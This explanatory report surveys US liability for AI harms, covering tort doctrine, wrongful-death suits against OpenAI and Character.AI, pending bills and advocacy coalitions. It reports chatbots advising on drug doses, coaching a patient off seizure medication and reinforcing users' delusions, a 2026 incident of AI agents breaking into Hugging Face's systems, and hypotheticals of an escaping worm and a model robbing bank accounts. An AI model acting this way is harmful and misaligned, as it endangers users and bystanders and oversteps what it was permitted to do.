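# Liability for AI harms: a measure that consumer, ethics and catastrophe advocates share and industry opposes

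## What is liability for AI harms, and what does American law already allow?

Liability for AI harms is the legal responsibility of a company that builds or uses an AI system to pay the people the system injures. In the United States it rests mostly on tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury, even if the two have no contract. Judges make most of this law case by case, each state has its own version, and legislatures can change it by statute. Tort law already covers AI companies, but there is dispute over how far it covers them and whether it should go further.

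Five constituencies, or groups with a common reason to care about AI policy, take part in that dispute. Consumer groups want to protect people who use AI products, especially children. Ethics groups work on discrimination, surveillance, sexual deepfakes and similar present-day wrongs. Catastrophe groups want to prevent an AI disaster that kills very large numbers of people. Industry groups speak for developers (the firms that build AI systems) and many deployers (the firms or people that put them to use). National-security groups worry about foreign rivals and weapons. Consumer, ethics and catastrophe groups have all asked for developers to pay for harms, while much of industry resists. Liability therefore looks like a bridge measure, which is a policy that several constituencies support, each for its own reasons. A no-regret measure is a policy that its backers consider worth adopting whichever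 view of AI's future proves right.

### From an injury to an award

Sam Nelson died of an accidental overdose in May 2025, at the age of 19, after taking Xanax, alcohol and kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. A year later his parents sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court. They say the chatbot at first refused to answer his questions about drugs and warned him of the risks, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026). They say that after OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model in 2024, ChatGPT advised him on doses and combinations as a doctor would, and encouraged him to take Xanax for the nausea that kratom causes. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking. It said that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that the version Nelson used is no longer available.

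To win damages for carelessness, the parents have to establish a duty, a breach of that duty, causation and a loss.

Duty is probably the easiest element to establish. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that under tort law everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. A company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they are customers. That seems to clearly include a user who asks a chatbot about drug doses.

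A breach is a failure to take reasonable care. Courts judge it by precedent, expert opinion and what careful firms in the same industry do, and they treat the violation of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of breach. Nelson's parents say that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o out to keep pace with Google and skipped needed safety testing. The earlier refusals help their case because they suggest that a more cautious chatbot was feasible and that OpenAI had already built one.

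Causation is harder to prove. The parents must show that the chatbot's answers led their son to take the combination, and that the combination killed him. OpenAI could reply that he was already experimenting with drugs and would have taken the combination anyway, or that he was partly to blame, a defense called comparative fault.

If the parents overcome these obstacles, a court can award compensatory damages, which cover their loss. It can also add punitive damages, which go beyond the loss to punish or deter. Courts ordinarily reserve punitive damages for conduct much worse than carelessness, but one proposal would use them to charge developers in advance for catastrophes that nobody could insure.

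### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

What the parents have to prove depends on the kind of liability they invoke. Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care, so a plaintiff suing an AI laboratory has to find out what its engineers did and persuade a jury that careful engineers would have acted differently. Strict liability applies even when the defendant took all reasonable care, so the plaintiff has to prove only that the defendant's activity caused her injury.

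One branch of strict liability covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a populated area. Courts weigh how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is to society and how common it is in the community. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that frontier AI development (work on the most capable general-purpose systems, which only a handful of firms do) could conceivably qualify, for instance if AI systems could carry out cyberattacks on their own. This was hypothetical in May 2024, but agents from OpenAI did roughly this in July 2026. However, judges are slow to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. They also tend to refuse this kind of strict liability once the dangerous object has left its maker's control, and a model may count as having left once the public can use it.

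Products liability law holds makers and sellers liable for injuries from defective products. It is partly strict and partly fault-based, in a mix that varies by state, though people often just call it strict. A plaintiff can allege a manufacturing defect (this item came out wrong), a design defect (every item is unsafe) or a failure to warn. The plaintiff in *St. Clair v. X.AI*, a New York suit over sexually explicit deepfakes that a chatbot made of her, alleges all three, along with negligence and public nuisance. Stone (2026) notes in *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* that she has sued only the tool's creator and none of the users who typed the prompts.

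Such claims require a product, and software has usually not counted as one. Van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on the question, and courts most often held that software is not a product unless it is inside a physical object. Two years later, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) similarly reports that courts have typically treated software as a service. The European Union has settled the question by legislation, and bills in Congress would do the same, but for now American plaintiffs have to persuade each court that software is a product.

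In California, plaintiffs may also have to prove a defect even when they plead negligence. Patients there sued the drug maker Gilead for holding back a safer HIV medicine while it went on selling an older one, which they conceded was not defective. The state's Supreme Court rejected their claim in 2026. It had "significant doubts" whether the maker of a nondefective product can be liable in negligence at all, according to *No Duty To Innovate* on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' commentary. The case did not involve AI, but it suggests that a chatbot user would need to show that the model she used was defective, not merely that the developer was slow to release a safer one it had already developed.

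### Three hypothetical cases

Van der Merwe and colleagues apply existing law to three hypothetical cases and think it plausible in each that a developer who failed to take due care would be liable.

They call the first one careless development. Researchers testing a new model's abilities prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a flaw in the company's containment, spreads to millions of machines and does great damage to property. The plaintiffs have a strong case, because no outsider misused the model and the company can hardly call the danger unforeseeable when its own staff asked for the worm. The rule on abnormally dangerous activities also fits better than usual, because the model never left the company's hands, though products liability fits badly because the company had sold nothing. The claim could still fail if nobody can trace the worm back to the laboratory, or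 because of the scale of the damage, since judges sometimes cut back liability that strikes them as "enormous" or "indeterminate". And a company can pay only what it has, so the threat of damages beyond that sum gives it no further reason to be careful.

In a case of autonomous misbehaviour, a user tells a released model to do something innocuous, such as make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted. Tort law typically doesn't compensate people for unforeseeable injuries, so the outcome depends heavily on how the court describes what happened. The developer did not foresee this particular theft, but it could arguably have foreseen that a model might break the law in pursuit of a goal. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability "nebulous and pliable", and say that courts may find an injury unforeseeable because holding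 the defendant liable for it seems unfair. Causation is also a serious obstacle. A customer whose account was emptied may never learn that an AI system was involved, or whose system it was. If she does, the developer, the firm that adapted the model and the user can all blame one another. If the court regards the model as a service, she also loses the design-defect claim and has to prove carelessness.

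In a case of intentional misuse, a company might release a powerful AI system without carefully checking how people could abuse it and without reasonably effective safeguards. A criminal then uses the system to build a worm he could not have built otherwise, and the worm causes millions of dollars of damage. The company will blame the criminal. Under the modern approach, a third party's misuse relieves the defendant of liability only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. AI companies would struggle to argue that, because many of them have publicly warned about exactly this kind of misuse. A jury would then decide whether the safeguards were adequate, but some courts would not let the case reach a jury. Several courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable shootings, on the ground that such liability would be bad for society or too hard for courts to administer.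 States differ widely on guns, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect that they could differ as widely on AI.

### What courts have said so far

The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot is a product came in a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. He had talked at length with chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented personalities, and believed he had fallen in love with one named after a character in *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), she alleged that the company did not tell her or offer him help when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

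The defendants asked the federal court to dismiss the case, but in May 2025 the judge let most of it proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. Garcia alleged that the design was defective because the characters had human mannerisms, the app did not check users' ages, and users could not exclude indecent content or report problems. According to Mondaq's *Is An AI Chatbot A "Product"?*, the court reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". The court kept Google in the case as a component maker because Garcia alleged that it had supplied technology and infrastructure the app depended on. It also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

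Lawyers disagree about how much this settled. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the court determined that the chatbot was a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, which takes the defence's side, describes the question as open. The cautious reading seems better, because on a motion to dismiss a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would add up to a claim. National Law Review notes that the court refused in July 2025 to certify the ruling for an early appeal. The parties then settled before any decision on the merits. So the ruling is one trial judge's view, which no higher court has reviewed and other courts are free to reject.

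More suits have been filed against OpenAI, but they have not got as far. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, summarises eight of them. Five are wrongful-death claims, which relatives bring on behalf of someone who has died; the dead were aged 16 to 48, and the youngest was Adam Raine. Four of the eight rely on the rule that breaking a protective statute can count as a breach of duty, and argue that ChatGPT gave the kind of aid and encouragement to suicide that California's penal code forbids. In a purely procedural order in February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco coordinated twelve suits as the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that by July there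 were about two dozen suits, and that plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more.

The plaintiffs say that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to please and agree with its users, and that this design fed delusions and suicidal thinking. Blaming the design is the approach that worked for Garcia, and a more recent complaint extends it. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after coming off her seizure medicine on a 25-day schedule that, her parents say, ChatGPT drew up. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports their argument that OpenAI's published rulebook for its models makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule that no user can override, but ranks its guidance against regulated medical advice lower. They argue that OpenAI could have made the medical rule equally firm. This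 is unusually direct evidence that a safer design was available, although the allegations remain unproven.

OpenAI contests these suits on several grounds. In the coordinated cases it calls ChatGPT a "software based service", and if the judge agrees, the product liability claims fail. It also disputes causation. In Raine's case it argues that ChatGPT directed him to crisis lines, relatives or other help more than 100 times, a defence that AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* appears to quote. A jury might take that as proof of reasonable care, or might equally ask why ChatGPT continued the conversation after detecting the danger so many times.

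Some plaintiffs never used the chatbot but are suing over someone else's misuse of it, as in the hypothetical. Families of the victims and survivors of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University are suing OpenAI over what ChatGPT told the gunman. OpenAI argues that a chatbot's maker is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product, "much less a defective one" (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those as well (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

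Other plaintiffs say that OpenAI had specific warning that a user was dangerous. After the mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, families sued OpenAI in California. Their lawyers say, in Edelson's *Artificial Intelligence*, that OpenAI's systems had flagged the killer's account months earlier, that about twelve employees saw an imminent risk of serious harm, and that the company's leadership overruled them. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that the company now argues it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to alert the authorities to a patient's credible threats. In another suit, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), a woman says that OpenAI's safety system shut down her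 stalker's account and that a human reviewer restored it the next day. She says that when she later wrote to the company for help, it promised to act and did nothing. If these allegations hold up, OpenAI will find it hard to call the harm unforeseeable. The dispute will then be about whether a company that knows one of its users is dangerous owes any duty to a stranger he threatens.

OpenAI has lost at least one motion, on a narrower point. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT, according to his estate, confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. His estate sued in federal court and hers in state court, and OpenAI argued that the federal case should give way to the state one. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) reports that Chief Judge Richard Seeborg rejected that argument in April 2026 because the two cases were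 not similar enough to count as parallel. He did not address whether ChatGPT was defective.

By late November 2026, there seems to have been no jury verdict against a chatbot maker and no ruling on the merits. In the closest case, which concerned social media, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child and awarded millions of dollars. The trial judge let the verdict stand in June 2026. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) explains that she held that Section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from liability for what other people post, covers the platforms' content but not their design. Chatbot plaintiffs may have an even stronger position, since a chatbot generates its own answers. But Meta expects to win on appeal, and a federal court in New York has dismissed addiction claims against the gambling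 company DraftKings because the state's products law requires a physical injury.

State governments have avoided some of these difficulties. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day in October 2026, four months after Florida did. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. A case about what a company told the public depends less on proof that the chatbot caused a particular death.

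### California's bar on "the AI did it"

California has also changed its tort law slightly by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may no longer argue in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. According to an analysis on Mondaq, lawmakers had in mind arguments like Air Canada's. The airline told a Canadian tribunal that its customer-service chatbot was a separate legal entity, and lost.

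In the hypothetical of the model that robs bank accounts, AB 316 would take away the developer's most obvious defence, that the model acted autonomously. The developer would still have better defences, since it could contest causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault. The statute does not create strict liability, although Nelson's parents cite it in their complaint as though proof of harm from the product were enough to make OpenAI liable, "no matter how clever, independent, willful, spiteful" the system may be. The statute's practical effect may be small, since courts would probably have rejected the autonomy defence anyway.

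### When the defendant cannot pay

A plaintiff who overcomes all these obstacles still needs a defendant with enough money to pay damages. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, was valued at $1 billion in 2023. On 12 October 2026 it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, in which a company reorganises or sells itself under court supervision. The filing listed assets and liabilities of between $50 million and $100 million each, and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property (Abraham, 2026, *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*). The company will close the platform if nobody offers to keep it running.

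Lawsuits were only part of the reason Character.ai filed for bankruptcy. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes the company as blaming "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The company was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month, largely on computing power and salaries. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports from the court papers that the company wants a single "global resolution" of the claims against it, including private lawsuits.

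Families who settled with Character and Google earlier in the year are probably better off than those who did not, though the terms are not public. For the others, the bankruptcy filing halts most litigation against Character and makes them unsecured creditors, who share whatever remains after the secured lenders and the costs of the case are paid. Disney's $20 million would cover between a fifth and two-fifths of the listed liabilities, before those costs. No ruling on the families' claims is known yet. Lawyers call a defendant in this position judgment-proof because it cannot pay the damages a court would award, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. The Garcia court's decision to keep Google in the case now looks more important than it did in 2025, because a bankruptcy does not ordinarily protect a solvent co-defendant.

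### After the agents got out

In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI and other developers entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission. The best-known case involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These incidents closely resemble the hypothetical of careless development, and one might have expected the affected organisations to be the first to sue.

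They do not appear to have done so. The first suit came on 29 September from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that Lotz (2026) describes as a public interest law group in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. LASST accuses OpenAI of violating California's anti-hacking statute and its Unfair Competition Law, and asks the court to order OpenAI to keep its agents out of other people's systems and change how it develops AI. Hugging Face, which worked with OpenAI to deal with the breach, has no part in the case (Business Today, *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*).

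LASST therefore has to show an injury of its own. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, LASST says the incident forced it to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public. This claimed injury is very different from an ordinary tort plaintiff's medical bill or ruined machine. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

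National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general responded to the same incidents a few days later by asking for an injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), quotes at length from the executives' warnings, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". In a tort case, such statements would be useful evidence that the harm was foreseeable. The complaint also cites Anthropic's filing for its public share offering, in which the company says that the entire insurance industry may be unable to underwrite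 a catastrophic AI incident.

The plaintiffs include the long-established consumer organisation Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative, and the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced systems. They are asking for an injunction but no money. So far, there is no public sign that any organisation whose systems the agents entered has received compensation.

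## Do consumer, ethics and catastrophe advocates want the same liability law?

Consumer, ethics and catastrophe groups have all written that developers should be held responsible for the harm their systems cause, but they agree much less on the details of a liability law, and several have left those details open. The drafters of such a law have to decide which harms count, whether the developer or the deployer pays, who can sue, and whether a company that took every precaution still has to pay. Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI were able to sue the same five developers in November partly because they asked for an injunction and no money, which is easier to agree on than a liability law.

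### The case for common ground

The clearest statement from a catastrophe group is the Center for AI Safety's one-page 2023 paper, *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*. The Center picked three of other people's proposals for dealing with AI's present harms that it thought would also help prevent a disaster. It put legal liability first, ahead of closer regulatory scrutiny and human oversight of automated systems. It quoted the AI Now Institute, an ethics group that studies the power of large technology companies. AI Now had objected to letting the developers of general-purpose AI give up responsibility through "a standard legal disclaimer", because the burden would then fall on downstream firms that lack the resources and access to reduce the risks. The Center added that liability could help redress misinformation and algorithmic bias, and would push companies to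 take safety seriously from the start.

This is good evidence that the Center for AI Safety wanted common ground with ethics groups, but weaker evidence that AI Now did, since the Center alone wrote the paper and chose the quotation.

A year later, Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, urged the two camps, which they called "doomers" and "ethicists", to stop feuding while industry lobbyists overtook them both. They listed liability last among the camps' shared interests, after public-sector expertise, better measurement of AI systems, outside audits and disclosure. They wrote that the camps "already seem to agree in broad strokes" that developers of unreasonably risky or harmful AI should be liable for the damage it causes.

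That formula could describe either negligence or strict liability. Negligence law can deal with a developer who carelessly releases an unreasonably risky system, but only strict liability would make a developer pay if it took care and its system still caused harm. Arnold and Toner did not choose between them. They asked policymakers to begin defining AI liability and warned that this would be difficult, because in cybersecurity it took decades for the White House to endorse a similar principle.

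Toner was a little more specific when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2024. The Center for Humane Technology's *Policy in Action* quotes her as wanting developers and deployers to have an incentive "to take reasonable care" when their products could cause serious damage. That sounds like a negligence standard for both groups.

The Center for Humane Technology belongs partly with the consumer groups and partly with the catastrophe groups, because it worries both about consumers hurt by badly designed products and about a reckless race to artificial general intelligence. Its own framework would treat an AI system as a product and give its developer the responsibilities of a manufacturer, including liability for unsafe design and inadequate warnings. Developers and deployers would also have to meet risk-management standards, and those that did would get a liability shield,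 which would protect them from some lawsuits. The Center's claim that consumers now have "no meaningful legal recourse" is too strong, given that Megan Garcia's suit survived a motion to dismiss and ended in a settlement.

Consumer groups have gone furthest. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a model law for legislatures, drafted on behalf of the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. More than 70 organisations endorsed it at its launch in January 2026, according to EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026). Their fields include consumer protection, digital rights, labour, children's safety and sexual violence. The June version lists the Data & Society Research Institute, from the ethics side, and the Alliance for Secure AI, from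 the catastrophe side. Organisations from all three constituencies have therefore backed a text that includes strict liability, which is probably the best single piece of evidence that liability is a bridge measure. But the bill covers only chatbots, and AI can harm people in other ways.

### What each group's rule would cover

Section 7 of the model bill makes a chatbot provider liable for any injury that its chatbot causes a user, even if the provider took all reasonable care and had no contract with the user. A provider is anyone who creates, distributes or makes available a chatbot, so a shop with a customer-service bot could be liable as well as the company that built it. The section also classifies chatbots as products, which would settle the question OpenAI is contesting in San Francisco.

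The bill gives injured users weaker remedies than section 7 suggests. A user whose privacy the provider violated can sue for $5,000 per violation, or for her actual loss if that is greater. For the disclosure rules, such as the duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine, the $5,000 covers all violations together. Either way, a court can add punitive damages for reckless and knowing violations. Section 7 has no remedy of its own, so the family of a user who died would presumably bring an ordinary products liability suit, and could get punitive damages only if the state's general law allowed them.

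Catastrophe advocates disagree among themselves about strict liability. The Legal Priorities Project, a research group, recommended it to the US Senate for cases where someone uses AI to attack critical infrastructure or to cause harm with certain high-risk weapons. It recommended the same rule for malicious use of stolen or openly released models. Others who share its worries think strict liability is a mistake. They argue that nobody can yet guarantee how a model will behave, so it is unfair to hold a developer liable regardless of its precautions, and that Congress is unlikely to do so. They also point out that "strict" products liability still requires proof of a defect, which often amounts to proof of fault. They would rather keep a fault-based rule and make the developer prove that it was careful.

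Defenders of strict liability reply that somebody has to bear the loss, and that it is fairer for the company that created the risk to bear it than a bystander. They also doubt that anyone would bring a negligence suit over a modest loss, because proving what went wrong inside an AI laboratory would cost more than the plaintiff could recover. This argument should appeal to consumer groups, whose typical plaintiff has suffered a modest loss.

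| Group and text | Harms covered | Who pays | Fault or strict | Who may sue | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer: Winters and colleagues | Any injury to a chatbot's user; violations of privacy and disclosure rules | Developer or deployer | Strict for injuries | Users; attorneys general, district attorneys and municipalities | Ordinary damages for injuries; statutory and punitive damages for privacy and disclosure violations; injunctions |
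| Consumer and catastrophe: Center for Humane Technology | Harm from unsafe design or inadequate warnings | Mainly the developer, as manufacturer | Products liability, with limited protection for firms that meet standards | Consumers | Compensation |
| Ethics: AI Now, as the Center for AI Safety quotes it | Harms from general-purpose AI | The original developer, and not only downstream firms | Open | Open | No escape through disclaimers; otherwise open |
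| Catastrophe: Center for AI Safety | Present harms such as bias and misinformation, and future societal-scale harm | Companies that design AI systems | Open; the Legal Priorities Project wants strict liability for some attacks | Open | Open |

Much of the apparent agreement comes from details left unspecified. AI Now and the Center for AI Safety can both endorse "liability" because neither passage says who may sue or for how much. The consumer groups had to specify every detail, and they used the cases they knew best, those of chatbot users who come to harm or whose private conversations a company sells.

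Their rule would do very little about a catastrophe. If a criminal used a chatbot to build a computer worm that shut down a hospital, and patients died, the no-fault rule in section 7 would not help their families, because the patients never used the chatbot. The families could still rely on the clause that makes chatbots products, since products liability law generally protects bystanders too, but they would have to prove a defect. Hugging Face would have a weaker claim, because the model bill defines a chatbot as a system that simulates conversation, which hardly describes an agent breaking into a company's servers. And if the damage were larger than the developer's assets, the bill would provide no other source of compensation and would not deter the developer from taking the risk. Gabriel Weil proposed punitive damages to try to deal with that problem.

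A rule limited to catastrophes, such as strict liability for attacks on infrastructure, would do nothing for a job applicant rejected by biased software, a woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake, or a teenager who became dependent on a companion bot. Ethics groups would therefore have little reason to campaign for it.

### New Jersey's version of the model bill

Legislators had introduced the model bill in seven states by July 2026, according to Fairplay. Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced a federal version, H.R. 9619, on 9 July. EPIC (2026) says the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and individuals could enforce it. EPIC's summary covers privacy, disclosure, monthly risk assessments and the removal of harmful features for minors, but does not mention the model bill's no-fault rule for injuries.

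New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 does include that rule. The Assembly Public Safety and Preparedness Committee reported the bill favourably two weeks after its introduction on 5 October 2026. It then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and neither house has passed it.

National Law Review explains how far A5607 departs from New Jersey's existing law. The state already has strict products liability, but a plaintiff must prove that the product was defective. The maker can defend a design by showing that no practical alternative existed, and a seller can often escape a strict liability claim by identifying the manufacturer. A5607 would make a provider liable for "any injury" to a user from the use of its chatbot. It does not expressly state whether the user must prove a defect or whether those defences would still apply.

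The bill's effect depends largely on how courts would fill that gap. If no defect is necessary, a provider might have to pay a user who followed sound cooking advice and burnt herself. A judge would probably try to avoid that result, most easily by interpreting the bill as still requiring a defect. The bill would then mainly establish that a chatbot is a product, which would still matter to plaintiffs but is much less than absolute liability.

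The bill also covers more firms than the chatbot laws of California and New York, which apply to companion chatbots. It has no exception for customer service or productivity tools. Each violation would carry a civil penalty of $5,000, and a user harmed by a breach of the privacy and operational rules could sue for at least that much. As in the model, the no-fault duty protects only users, so it would not help the families of people killed by a chatbot's user.

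### The AI LEAD Act

The closest thing to a common text in Congress is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025). Democrat Dick Durbin of Illinois and Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced it on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. PolicyRisk's bill tracker page, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed it as "Introduced" at the end of August 2026. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first.

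The Act covers AI systems of every kind and classifies them as products. Under Section 101, a claimant can win against a developer by showing any one of four things: the developer was careless in designing the system, the developer was careless in its instructions and warnings, the system failed to meet an express promise, or the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it. On the fourth ground, the developer is liable even if it "exercised all possible care".

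For a design claim, a plaintiff normally has to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that the system was not reasonably safe without it. She doesn't have to prove this if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". It is unclear whether the requirement also applies to the no-fault claim, because the clause refers to the paragraph on carelessness but uses the words "unreasonably dangerous" from the no-fault paragraph. If courts apply it to both claims, the Act's strict liability will be much less strict than the term suggests.

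Several of the Act's provisions would help the families now suing OpenAI. It defines harm to include mental anguish and emotional distress, as well as death, physical injury, financial loss and property damage. A developer that answers a failure-to-warn claim by arguing that the danger was obvious would first have to overcome a presumption that it was not obvious to a user under 18. The Act would treat a system as defective if it violates an applicable safety regulation, while compliance would only be evidence in the developer's favour. The Center for Humane Technology's framework is more favourable to firms that comply. The Act would apply to any suit filed after its enactment, even if the death occurred before then.

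Ethics groups would get part of what they want. Section 201 bars developers from using their contracts with deployers to waive rights or unreasonably limit liability, which is very close to what AI Now asked for. But deployers are liable only in narrow circumstances, mainly when they substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it. An employer who used a biased screening tool exactly as its developer intended would owe a rejected applicant nothing under this Act, though discrimination law would still apply. The applicant could sue the developer for her financial loss if she could prove carelessness or a defect. The Act does not list discrimination or loss of privacy as harms in their own right.

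The Act offers catastrophe groups more than a chatbot bill does, because it covers agents and injured bystanders. Its definition of a system's design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not easily argue that a dangerous ability was not part of the product. But the no-fault claim and the ordinary design claim both concern the system "at the time of sale or distribution", so they may not cover a model that escapes during testing, when the developer has distributed nothing. Section 301 allows suits by attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals but does not list companies, so Hugging Face apparently could not sue in its own name. A deployer can be held liable in place of an insolvent developer, but few deployers could pay for a catastrophe that had bankrupted a frontier laboratory.

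The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* lists twelve organisations that endorsed the bill. Three do legal work: the Tech Justice Law Project, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers. Two parents' groups, ParentsSOS and Parents RISE!, also endorsed it, as did Fairplay and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. The others were the Transparency Coalition, Issue One, the Human Line Project, Encode AI and one AI company, Bria AI.

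Child-safety and victims' organisations dominate the list. Encode AI, which also works on catastrophic risk, comes closest to representing catastrophe advocates, but its statement compares AI to cars, toys and pharmaceuticals and does not mention catastrophe. Neither the Center for AI Safety nor AI Now is on the list. The Center for Humane Technology is not on it either, but it commended the sponsors in *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* for putting liability at the core of the bill.

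Even the AI LEAD Act's endorsers do not all seem to want the same thing. Vered Horesh, Bria AI's chief AI strategy officer, said that the Act's "greatest value lies in moving beyond punishment after the fact" by setting clear standards for responsible development. But the sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, explains that the Act does not prescribe particular steps. It makes companies pay after someone has been hurt and leaves them to work out how to prevent such injuries.

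The Act would preempt, or displace, state law only where the two conflict, and it expressly permits states to adopt more protective rules. A federal law that preempted state law more broadly could override a statute like A5607.

### Senator Blackburn's draft

In March 2026 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, released a discussion draft with a very similar liability scheme. Developers would face negligence, strict liability and warranty claims for physical, financial, reputational and psychological harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026). Deployers would be liable as developers if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Claimants would again not need to show an alternative design if the existing one was manifestly unreasonable.

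But liability is a small part of Blackburn's draft, which runs to nearly 300 pages. The draft would also repeal Section 230 after two years, remove AI training on copyrighted works from fair use, and bar minors from AI companions. Providers of high-risk systems would have to undergo annual audits for viewpoint discrimination and political bias. A consumer group might welcome the liability title and the rules for children but be asked to support the political-bias audits as well.

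For the most advanced systems, the draft relies mainly on measures other than liability. Developers would have to take part in federal evaluations or face fines of at least $1 million a day. They could owe these fines before anyone was hurt, and the money would go to the government rather than to victims.

The draft's general savings clause protects "generally applicable law", including common law, so ordinary state tort suits would probably still be allowed. As of 24 March 2026, when Barnes & Thornburg described the draft, Blackburn had not formally introduced it and it was not before any committee.

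### Proposals after the Hugging Face breach

The agents' break-in at Hugging Face led to bills meant to protect a different kind of victim. On 30 September 2026, Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. Senators from both parties pushed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, as Grande reported in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (2026). Supporting such liability put Hawley at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

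Hawley called for liability without basing his case on catastrophic risk. He said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and complained of company executives' "talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The hearing's best-known safety expert was Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He instead asked the government and companies to publish more about what models can do, how well safeguards work and what has gone wrong (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Such disclosures would give plaintiffs evidence, so the two requests are compatible, but a legislature can require disclosure without expanding liability, or the reverse.

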